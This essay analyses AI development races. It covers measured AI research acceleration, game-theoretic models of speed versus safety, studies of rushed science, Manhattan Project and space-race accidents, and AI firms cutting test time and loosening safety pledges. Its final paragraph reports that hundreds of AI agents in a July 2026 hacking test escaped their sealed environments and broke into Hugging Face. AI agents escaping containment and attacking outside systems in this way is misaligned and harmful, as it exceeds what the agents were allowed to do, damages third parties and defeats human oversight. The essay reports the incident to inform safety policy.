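A shortage of researchers is the bottleneck that is changing fastest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how much the company's coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) speed up its own work. In October, the agents completed without human help 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI's researchers are increasingly using the agents. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures that growth by what the usage would cost at list prices.

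The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The work they don't speed up limits the overall gain. If agents made half of a researcher's work four times as fast and didn't change the speed of the other half, the work as a whole would go only 1.6 times as fast. In July, METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, noted that Anthropic had reported an eightfold rise in the code its staff added. Staff estimated their own productivity gains at around fourfold in one report and twofold in another, and both reports urged caution.

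In November METR examined Anthropic from the inside and concluded that research there had sped up over the past year and that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the increase (Tadepalli, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to more than one reading (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

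Tadepalli objects that faster researchers give a company a reason to buy more chips for experiments. Counting those chips cuts AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous thread begun in 2024, suggests instead that Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit as OpenAI from training models to reason at length, but later. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company learned to train them this way, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. This fits an analysis by Epoch AI, in which three out of four measures of AI ability sped up at around the time reasoning models appeared. On that account, the extra speed came from a new method, and researchers working urgently can look for such a method but cannot schedule its discovery.

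The most dramatic figures come from OpenAI's measure of how well its models predict text before any further training. OpenAI tested 13 models on its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the models' average error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

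AI-automated research could explain this, but so could a backlog of research. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to train larger base models, and that its president described the model released around the turning point as two years of research arriving at once. The company also had unused computing power to apply to the improved method. If the backlog explanation is right, the steep fall should flatten once the backlog is gone. A few more models would help decide between the two explanations.

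### What a government sprint would add

Tadepalli uses a simple model that gives a rough answer. Researchers, human or AI, think of ideas and write the code, and chips test them:

speed of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Suppose that a developer is three years from some goal at its present pace. The formula gives these results for a sprint that helps only that developer:

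| What the sprint provides | Speed | Time to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 20% more computing | 1.09 times | 2.8 years |
| Twice the computing | 1.37 times | 2.2 years |
| Twice the labour | 1.46 times | 2.0 years |
| Twice of both | 2 times | 1.5 years |

The exponents are a modelling choice. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, interprets the Anthropic evidence as showing that more research labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress there without running into a shortage of computing power. He still thinks a shortage is plausible later, in which case extra labour would help less than the table shows. The formula also assumes that twice as many researchers are twice as useful, which Levin and Maas doubt.

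While chips are scarce, the top two rows seem the most realistic for a sprint that leaves the companies separate. Such a sprint would save the leading developer between a few months and most of a year. Some estimates put the gap between American and Chinese models at about that length, so the time saved would have some value to a government that cares about coming first. But the speedup would be much smaller than that of the Manhattan Project, which turned a neglected research topic into a weapon in three years. Commercial competition has already brought in most of the money and talent, and it gives developers plenty of reason to hurry. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist said that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

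A sprint's money and pressure would also probably speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety, unless the government reserved some of the money for safety. A developer can measure its models' prediction error within hours and see whether an idea helped, but there is no comparable test of whether a much more capable system will stay under control.

The US government could speed up research further by merging the leading developers into one project. If three equal companies pooled their researchers and chips, the combined project would be three times as fast as any one of them under the formula. The real gain would be smaller, because the three teams would have many of the same ideas and secrecy rules would slow down people who are used to sharing code. The merger would also end the competition that now makes the developers hurry, so the government would have to rely on fear of China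 instead to maintain the urgency.

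## Modelling when competition makes developers take more risk

Saving a few months isn't worth it if the developer does so by skipping safety work. Nobody can rerun the Manhattan Project without the fear of Germany to see how much that fear reduced caution, so researchers have built mathematical models of the choice between speed and safety. The models show what has to be true for competition to make a developer less careful, but they can't give the real chance of an AI disaster.

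### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team decides how careful to be, and care slows it down. The fastest team wins, and the care it took fixes the chance that its AI causes a disaster. The model uses six quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, or how good it is at building AI. Each team gets a random value between 0 and µ.
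- µ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks.
- *s* is a team's safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another, from 0 to 1.
- Δ is the best team's lead in capability over the second-best.

A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with no enmity doesn't care which team succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

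Suppose there are two teams and µ is 1.5. The best possible team then starts 1.5 points ahead of the worst, and a team that drops all its precautions gains 1 point. Suppose also that neither team knows how good either of them is. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, and winning in place of an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

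*s* × *e* / µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

With an enmity of 1, both teams choose a safety level of 1.5/2 = 0.75, which leaves a 25 per cent chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.25, the formula gives 3. Safety can't go above 1, so neither team gains by cutting corners and both are completely safe.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader only has to be fast enough that the second team won't try to overtake. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*, the second team would have to lower its safety to *s* − Δ to draw level, and winning would then be worth *s* − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader picks that level. A leader half a point ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5 if enmity is 1, and complete safety if enmity is 0.25.

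In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, each then chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams gamble more. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1.5, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 0.25 | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.25 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
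|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 25% | 0% | 70% |
| Only its own | 23% | 50% | 38% | 75% |
| Everyone's | 16% | 52% | 33% | 75% |

Nobody has measured enmity or µ for AI, so the pattern in these figures matters more than the values, which are not forecasts. Higher enmity raises the risk in every row, and adding teams almost always does too. But adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 2.1 per cent for two teams but 0.5 per cent for five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

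More recent work also finds that having many competitors is dangerous. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues modelled an industry with a fixed pool of resources and found that dividing the pool among more companies shifts resources towards speed. This is an argument for merging the leading American developers that doesn't depend on whether a merged project would be faster.

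The most surprising result is that the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that can't tell where it stands has less reason to gamble. In the two-team columns above, letting teams know everyone's capability rather than only their own makes the race safer when enmity is low, but slightly more dangerous when it is high. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams might sometimes do better to keep their knowledge private, though they add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

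### When luck can beat a small lead

That result depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the team with the lower score a chance. In their model, which has two states, the leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

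where the lead is the difference between the two scores and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 73 per cent chance when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win, which is the case that Armstrong and colleagues studied.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then greatly increases the chance of winning. They also find that learning a rival's capability can either reduce or increase the danger. States may relax if they discover that they are far apart, or cut their precautions sharply if they discover that they are close. The increase in danger outweighs the reduction only when the race is very decisive. In their worked example, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private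 knowledge only when decisiveness, *m*, is above about 6. A race in which states don't know even their own capabilities is never more dangerous than one in which each state knows only its own.

AI could be either kind of race. If the next big advance comes from training a larger version of the last model, the developer with the most chips will probably get there first, and *m* is high. If it needs a new idea, a smaller developer could get there first by luck. The same reasoning suggests that exaggerated claims about rapid, certain progress are themselves dangerous, because they make a race look more decisive than it is.

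Emery-Xu and colleagues drop a second assumption, that only the winner can cause a disaster. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution and is tempted to rely on the other's, so both become less careful. This fits AI better than the original model because several developers build and release powerful systems at around the same time.

The Cold War cases used to illustrate the model include the missile gap, in which the Americans hurried because they wrongly thought they were behind. The example is imperfect because the main American response was to build more missiles. The model fixes each state's resources in advance, so it can show a frightened state becoming less careful but not one that simply spends more.

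### When a state can wait

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that learn more about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. Deploying more power improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the chance of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well.

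In the model, better safety techniques can raise the total risk, an effect called risk compensation. In an example with fairly low enmity, both states use their most powerful version if it has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster on each attempt. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind can hold back. Suppose researchers lower the chance from 18 to 16 per cent, which leads the state that is behind to go ahead too. If each state makes one attempt, the chance that at least one causes a disaster rises from 18 per cent to 1 − 0.84², or 29 per cent.

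The finding is most relevant to a modest safety improvement that makes a dangerous system look barely acceptable to people who had been refusing to use it. A large enough improvement still lowers the total risk. So does any improvement once both states are using their most powerful version anyway, which is more likely when enmity is high.

The other finding, from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is that a close race is more dangerous if enmity is moderate, or if the state behind has little chance of winning with what it has. In those cases, the state behind waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. But if enmity is high and the state behind could still win with a cruder version of the technology, the danger is greatest while it is behind. After catching up, it can get the same performance more safely, so it has less reason to gamble.

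China's developers are very capable and months behind the American ones, so the second description may fit them if the two governments come to see each other as enemies. Keeping China slightly behind would then be more dangerous than letting it catch up or leaving it far behind. Stafford and colleagues caution against relying on their model to manage the gap, and think reducing the enmity may be better.

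### When companies can respond to each other

In the autumn of 2026 the heads of several AI companies said they supported pacing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask whether two companies that care only about profit would ever pace themselves without a government forcing them. In their model, each company chooses its speed from moment to moment and can see what the other has built. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than AI can at full speed. When the best AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that ends their profits for good.

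The companies race when the danger is low and slow down when it is high, because racing is then no longer stable. In between, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do. In that middle range, a public promise to slow down could affect the outcome even though it isn't binding.

Suppose that both companies' profits grow by 20 per cent a year if they race and by 10 per cent if they keep to the speed of safety research. If racing brings a constant risk of disaster, both do better at the slower speed only when that risk is above about 10 per cent a year. Few members of the public would accept a risk anywhere near that high. The threshold is so high because the companies in the model count only their own lost profits. A company that also cared about everyone else would stop racing at a lower risk.

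Information about rivals helps here, because a company that can hide its best model for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating on a pause more tempting. Armstrong and colleagues find that information can hurt, but the results don't conflict, because the teams in their model choose once and can't reward or punish each other afterwards.

| | Does knowing more about a rival add danger? | Is a close race the most dangerous? | Assumption that explains the answer |
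|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Yes, compared with knowing nothing | Yes | Teams choose once, and the best score always wins |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Mainly when small leads decide the race | Yes, if both know it is close | Luck can beat a small lead |
| Stafford and colleagues | They don't test this | Not if a bitter, capable rival is slightly behind | States can wait and learn |
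| Fudenberg and Koh | No, it makes pacing easier | Not necessarily, as tied companies can pause together | Companies see and answer each other's moves |

The last of these assumptions seems more realistic for AI companies, which release models every few months and watch each other closely, than for governments, which could hide a military AI project for years.

### What fear of an enemy changes

Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state's enmity, or how much it minds losing the race, is greater if the winner is an old rival or if the technology is powerful enough to make second place dangerous. Comparing AI with the Manhattan Project raises enmity in both ways, because it likens China to wartime Germany and AI to the bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks if the other country building a bomb had been Britain.

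Fear also makes the rival seem closer. A leader that is 0.6 points ahead with an enmity of 0.75 chooses a safety level of 0.8, by the formula Δ/*e*. If it comes to believe that its lead is only 0.3 and that losing would be as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1), it chooses 0.3. This raises the chance of disaster from 20 to 70 per cent, even though the rival has done nothing.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the extreme of enmity, where racers think that coming second is infinitely bad. In the model, such racers will give up any safeguard for more speed, however large the potential catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues think that officials who found second place unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI.

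But fear does not always make a team less careful. In the example where two teams know nothing about their capabilities, both stay completely safe until enmity passes 0.75. Below that level, skipping precautions gains a team too little to justify the danger, so a politician could make the public a good deal more hostile to the rival without making either team less careful.

The models of races between states also leave out the most obvious response to fear, working harder. A frightened racer is likely to work harder without cutting safety if it has slack to draw on and its safety work takes money rather than time. The Manhattan Project often met both conditions, as when DuPont left room for extra reactor fuel. AI developers have much less slack, and any chip used to test a model for dangerous behaviour could be training the next model instead. Some tests also take time that money can't shorten,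 so a month of testing delays a release by a month. Fear is therefore more likely to reduce safety in AI than it was in the bomb project, unless a government requires every developer to run the tests.

Fear probably affects governments more than companies. A company that expects to go bankrupt if it loses already has an enmity close to 1, since bankruptcy is about as bad for it as a disaster that shuts it down. A government can survive losing a commercial race, so it has less reason to take risks until someone persuades it that losing threatens its survival.

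### The Trojan horse race

Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, thinks that people who call AI a race often confuse going fast with having a good reason to go fast. Many developers are going fast, but that doesn't show that it is in their interest. Similarly, chess champions who play furiously at an event that gives prizes only for checkers are making a mistake, not competing in a chess tournament.

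Grace suggests thinking of AI as a Trojan horse race. Several cities are dragging wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that an enemy will get a horse inside first and profit from the contents. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. Even if other cities are dragging their horses in, it doesn't follow that a city should do the same.

This matters because people use the race to justify imposing large risks on others and giving up on persuading rivals to stop. Both justifications depend on hurrying being the best selfish choice. If it isn't, rivals also have a reason to stop, and persuading them may be easier than it looks.

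The strength of the objection depends on whom the soldiers attack. Suppose each horse has a 30 per cent chance of holding soldiers, and a city loses a quarter of what it values if a rival gets the treasure first. If the soldiers sack only the city that let them in, a city can expect to keep at most 70 per cent of what it values by hauling in a horse and at least 75 per cent by waiting, so it should wait.

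If the soldiers sack every city, waiting protects nobody unless the rival waits too. If the rival goes ahead, waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.75, or about 0.53, while getting the treasure first is worth 0.7. Hurrying is then the better choice, as long as it guarantees victory and doesn't raise the chance of soldiers above about 47 per cent.

Loss of control over a very powerful AI looks more like the second case, since such a system is unlikely to stay inside one country. So the danger in the prize is not enough to show that racing is a mistake. Grace's objection holds only if haste makes the prize much more dangerous or the rival would stop if others did. Both conditions are plausible for AI, and the second is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

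*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that teams can always make their AI completely safe by going slower, but a city with a sealed horse isn't safe at any speed. If nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe, a slower race helps only if people use the extra time to learn how to look inside it.

### Rushed science

The models assume that people cut corners when they fear a rival. The best evidence that they do comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores every structure on how well it fits the experimental data, to measure quality without relying on anyone's opinion.

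Hill and Stein took about 20,000 structures and predicted how often other scientists would cite each one, using only what researchers knew before they started. Promising structures, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, were about 60 per cent more likely to end in a race between teams than unpromising ones at the 10th. Scientists finished the promising structures more than two months sooner, but the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

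One possible explanation is that important proteins are harder to work on. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at federally funded groups whose job was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published only about 20 per cent of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80 per cent for other scientists, so they had less reason to race. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the quality of these groups' structures should have fallen as much on promising proteins as other scientists' did. It fell much less. The difference implies that competition made scientists finish promising structures about four months, or roughly 20 per cent, sooner and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move a structure from the middle of the quality ranking to about a third of the way up from the bottom.

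Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with some early results. They told some that a rival team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and others that it almost certainly wasn't. Those with a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those without. They also planned slightly fewer checks. Their score on an index of care was 3.4 per cent lower, and the most important checks, such as repeating the main experiment, fell by 5 to 10 per cent. More than 8,000 researchers in other fields gave broadly similar answers. These are scientists' statements about what they would do, not observations of what they did, and most of those invited did not reply. Still, planned time fell by about a third while planned checking fell by only a few per cent, which suggests that much of the response to a rival is extra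 effort.

The stakes in these races were modest. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a structure were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish their work, though the winners got more attention. If scientists cut corners for such small stakes, AI developers probably don't need a threat to national survival to do the same. But developers have a stronger reason to be careful, because an AI disaster would hurt them too, whereas a poor protein structure hardly hurts the scientist who made it.

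Later teams repaired most of the damage by solving the same protein structures again. A team that wants a better structure usually has to start from scratch, and Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. Developers can also retrain a model that turns out to be unreliable, but they could not retrain one that had escaped human control.

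### Races in the laboratory

Experimenters can assign competition at random, which was not possible in the archive study. In 2019 Leonid Tiokhin and Maxime Derex had people guess the main colour of a grid by uncovering its tiles. Players who had to beat a rival to the answer uncovered fewer tiles and guessed wrong more often. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) review older contest experiments in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and report that people often take more risks when their chance of winning is low or when the winner takes nearly everything.

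Fernández Domingos and Han ran an experiment in which pairs of players repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player one step forward and an Unsafe choice one and a half. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game, an Unsafe choice earned 1.4 points more in that round than a Safe one, whatever the rival did. But it also raised the player's chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

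Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted they would be. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that the rival's last move mattered most. In their fullest analysis, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds that a player would choose Unsafe next by about 80 per cent. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks.

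The finding about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It was not one of the original predictions, and it is statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. The game's rules may also explain it, because only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback. A player far behind therefore had almost nothing to lose by gambling, unlike a developer whose system might harm everyone.

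The response to the rival's last move is more useful because it can reduce risk as well as increase it. Players were more likely to switch to Safe after their rival chose Safe. This fits the researchers' computer model of the game, in which always choosing Unsafe did best when risk was low, but starting with Safe and then copying the rival did best at the highest risk. Fudenberg and Koh find something similar for companies, which pace themselves when they believe the danger is high and can see each other doing so.

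*Humans Are More Diverse* had leading language models play the same game, and the models' policies were more extreme than people's. If developers leave more decisions about speed and testing to AI agents, experiments on human players may become a poor guide to those decisions.

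## Reading the safety record of past races and of AI companies

Models and laboratory games can show that fear of a rival might make people less careful. To find out whether it has, we have to look at real races and what inquiries concluded when something went wrong.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists in Berkeley to think about bomb design. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to fuse the nitrogen in the air. Fusion releases energy, so if each patch of fusing air heated the next enough to fuse, the reaction would spread around the planet. Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton in person. Compton later wrote that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk.

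Hans Bethe soon found that an atomic bomb almost certainly could not ignite the atmosphere. Burning air gains energy from fusion and loses it as radiation, and the reaction dies out if the losses are larger at every temperature. Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, set out the full argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They found that the losses were always larger, but called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

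The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been above about three in a million. Bethe objected that there had never been any such chance. The reported limit was less strict than it sounds, because a three-in-a-million chance of killing the roughly 2.3 billion people then alive amounts to about 6,900 expected deaths, without counting anyone born later.

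The Manhattan Project mostly deserves credit for how it handled the question of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, since its scientists were in a desperate hurry but still checked before taking the risk. The weakness was that the physicists who made the calculation also wanted to build the bomb, and secrecy prevented anyone independent from looking for mistakes.

### Two deaths at Los Alamos

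On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks by hand around a ball of plutonium at Los Alamos to see how close he could bring it to a chain reaction. He dropped a brick onto the ball, causing a burst of radiation that killed him 25 days later. He had been working at night with only a guard in the room, against the laboratory's rules. The laboratory then required at least two people and audible alarms for such experiments.

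Nine months later Louis Slotin was showing a colleague a similar experiment with the same plutonium. He was using a screwdriver to hold two half-shells of beryllium apart, and it slipped. Slotin died nine days later. Enrico Fermi had reportedly warned him that he would be dead within a year if he carried on like that. This time the laboratory stopped hand experiments altogether and had people work by remote control.

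Japan had announced its surrender six days before Daghlian's accident, so fear of an enemy cannot explain either death directly. More plausibly, people had learned quick methods during the war and kept using them after the reason for hurrying had gone.

### Castle Bravo

In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used solid lithium fuel and could fit in an aircraft. The first American hydrogen device, tested the year before, was the size of a building. American designers were already working on solid fuel, and they tested it at Bikini Atoll on March 1, 1954, in the Castle Bravo test. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15.

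About 60 per cent of the lithium was lithium-7, which the designers had assumed would do almost nothing. Fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, which added a great deal of fuel. Toby Ord points out that the physicists made two major calculations about fusion, one on the atmosphere and one on this fuel, and got the second wrong.

The explosion dropped fallout on the people of Rongelap, whom the navy did not evacuate for two days, and on a Japanese fishing boat whose radio operator died that September. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the press that the wind had not followed the forecast. But according to a 1982 Defense Nuclear Agency history, the commanders heard at a midnight briefing, hours before the shot, that winds at 20,000 feet were blowing towards Rongelap. There was no independent inquiry at the time.

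The physics mistake might have happened even without a Soviet programme. The decision to fire in a doubtful wind looks more like haste, though the Soviets were not the only reason for it. Thousands of people and a fleet of ships were also waiting, and every day of delay cost money.

### Rockets and spacecraft

Soviet leaders were counting on the R-16, which used storable fuel, to replace their impractical first intercontinental missile. Khrushchev had been boasting of a missile force he didn't have, and officials wanted a test flight before the anniversary of the revolution on November 7, 1960. On October 23, with the fuelled rocket on its pad, engineers found leaks and electrical faults. Draining it would have meant a long delay, so Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, had them repair it where it stood. He sat on a chair nearby to hurry them along. The next day a switch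 moved through its sequence and fired the second-stage engine into the full tanks below. Counts of the dead, who included Nedelin, range from 74 to more than 120.

A commission under Leonid Brezhnev found that the test's leaders had been too confident and had made some decisions hastily, without considering the consequences. It punished nobody, on the grounds that the guilty were already dead. The government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash and kept the truth secret until 1989.

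On January 27, 1967, a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts while they were rehearsing a launch in a sealed cabin full of pure oxygen. An electrical fault probably started it. The astronauts could not open the hatch, which swung inward and took at least 90 seconds to remove. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket held no fuel. Its review board criticised the wiring, the amount of flammable material and the poor workmanship. NASA was working to President Kennedy's deadline of a Moon landing before 1970, and a 1965 review had found the spacecraft's builder late and careless. But the astronaut Frank Borman told Congress that the cause was a failure of imagination, and NASA had used pure oxygen safely for years.

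Secrecy between the rivals may have made things worse. Valentin Bondarenko, a Soviet trainee, had burned to death in an oxygen-rich chamber in 1961, and the Soviet government kept his death secret until the 1980s. American engineers had seen oxygen fires of their own, so knowing about his death might not have changed their minds.

Three months after the Apollo 1 fire, the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1. The Americans had flown ten crewed missions since the last Soviet one, and May Day was about a week away. All three uncrewed tests of the new spacecraft had gone wrong. A solar panel failed soon after launch, and Komarov died on his return when the main parachute stuck in its container and the reserve tangled. The investigators blamed the container. A second crew was due to fly the next day in a spacecraft of the same design, and would probably have died too.

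### How much of this was the race?

| Accident | Was the race still on? | Decision that looks hasty | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1945–46 | No | Keeping quick hand methods | Skilled people grew overconfident |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Yes | Firing in a doubtful wind | A mistake in nuclear physics |
| Nedelin, 1960 | Yes | Repairing a fuelled rocket | Unfamiliar, corrosive fuel |
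| Apollo 1, 1967 | Yes | Accepting poor workmanship | Years of luck with pure oxygen |
| Soyuz 1, 1967 | Yes | Flying a crew after failed tests | A fault the tests had missed |

Nedelin and Soyuz 1 are the strongest cases, because in each, people had seen the equipment fail and went ahead anyway. In the others, haste is only one of several plausible causes.

Accidents also happen without a rival. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, long after the moon race, and the presidential commission that investigated it found that NASA had been under pressure to fly more often than it could manage. That pressure came mainly from NASA's own promises about how often it would fly. Deadlines can therefore make people careless whether or not they come from a rival.

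Accident counts are also very weak evidence about the effects of racing, because the space race included so few crewed flights. Two of the shuttle's 135 flights, or about 1.5 per cent, killed their crews. From 1961 to the first moon landing, the United States made 21 crewed flights and had one fatal accident, if we count Apollo 1. Even if those flights had been exactly as safe as the shuttle, the chance of at least one fatal accident would have been 1 − 0.985²¹, or about 27 per cent.

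We also remember gambles that failed more readily than those that succeeded. In December 1968, NASA sent three men around the moon on Apollo 8, using a rocket that had flown only twice and had engine failures on its second flight. The lunar lander was late, and the CIA had warned that a Soviet crew might get there first. The mission succeeded, so nobody held an inquiry, and it is remembered as an act of courage. But NASA had also stopped flying astronauts for about 20 months after the Apollo 1 fire, in the middle of the race.

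To isolate the effect of racing, we would compare the same people doing similar work with and without a rival, as Hill and Stein nearly did with protein research. For AI, a surprise such as DeepSeek's release of R1 could allow this comparison. Suppose developers that compete directly with DeepSeek cut their testing from 30 days to 18 afterwards, while developers in other markets cut theirs from 30 to 26. The 8-day difference between the two cuts would be a fair estimate of the rival's effect if nothing else had affected the two groups differently. Counting skipped tests would be better than counting disasters, which are too rare, but nobody outside the companies has the data.

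### Less time to test

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, when it used to give them months. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some testers of o3 had less than a week. METR wrote the same month that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time.

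The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This could be partly true, since a computer can get through test questions in an hour that once took people a week. But automation doesn't obviously replace a tester who finds a problem in the third month by trying something nobody had thought of.

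### Safety promises that depend on rivals

That April OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. A new clause lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Critics saw the beginnings of a race to the bottom, since the least careful developer could now lower the standard for others.

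OpenAI's reasoning is fairly sound when applied to misuse. If a rival's unguarded model will already help someone make a weapon, a second model that does the same adds little risk. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because each system adds another chance of an accident. If two developers each run an independent 5 per cent risk of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10 per cent.

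Anthropic went further by dropping a safety promise on February 24, 2026. In 2023 it had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version of the policy as a way to strengthen what had worked and make its decisions easier to scrutinise. An executive told *Time* more bluntly that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reports.

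Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pause with regular risk reports, outside review, a roadmap for safety work and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. *Time* reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers stop, careless ones will set the pace.

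Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told *Time* that Anthropic seemed to be moving into triage because methods of assessing risk were not keeping up with the models. He worried that without a fixed threshold that triggers a halt, danger could rise slowly with no single moment that set off an alarm. Anthropic also issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, which makes it harder for outsiders to track, though many of the changes may be small.

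This is the clearest documentary evidence that rivals affect a developer's safety commitments, because an executive gave competition as a reason. But the evidence has limits. Earlier versions already warned that Anthropic might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, so the promise had always been weaker than it sounded. Also, a company that wanted to drop a burdensome promise for other reasons could give pressure from rivals as a more respectable explanation.

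### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of exercises, each in a sealed environment, with some of the usual safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. Hundreds of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

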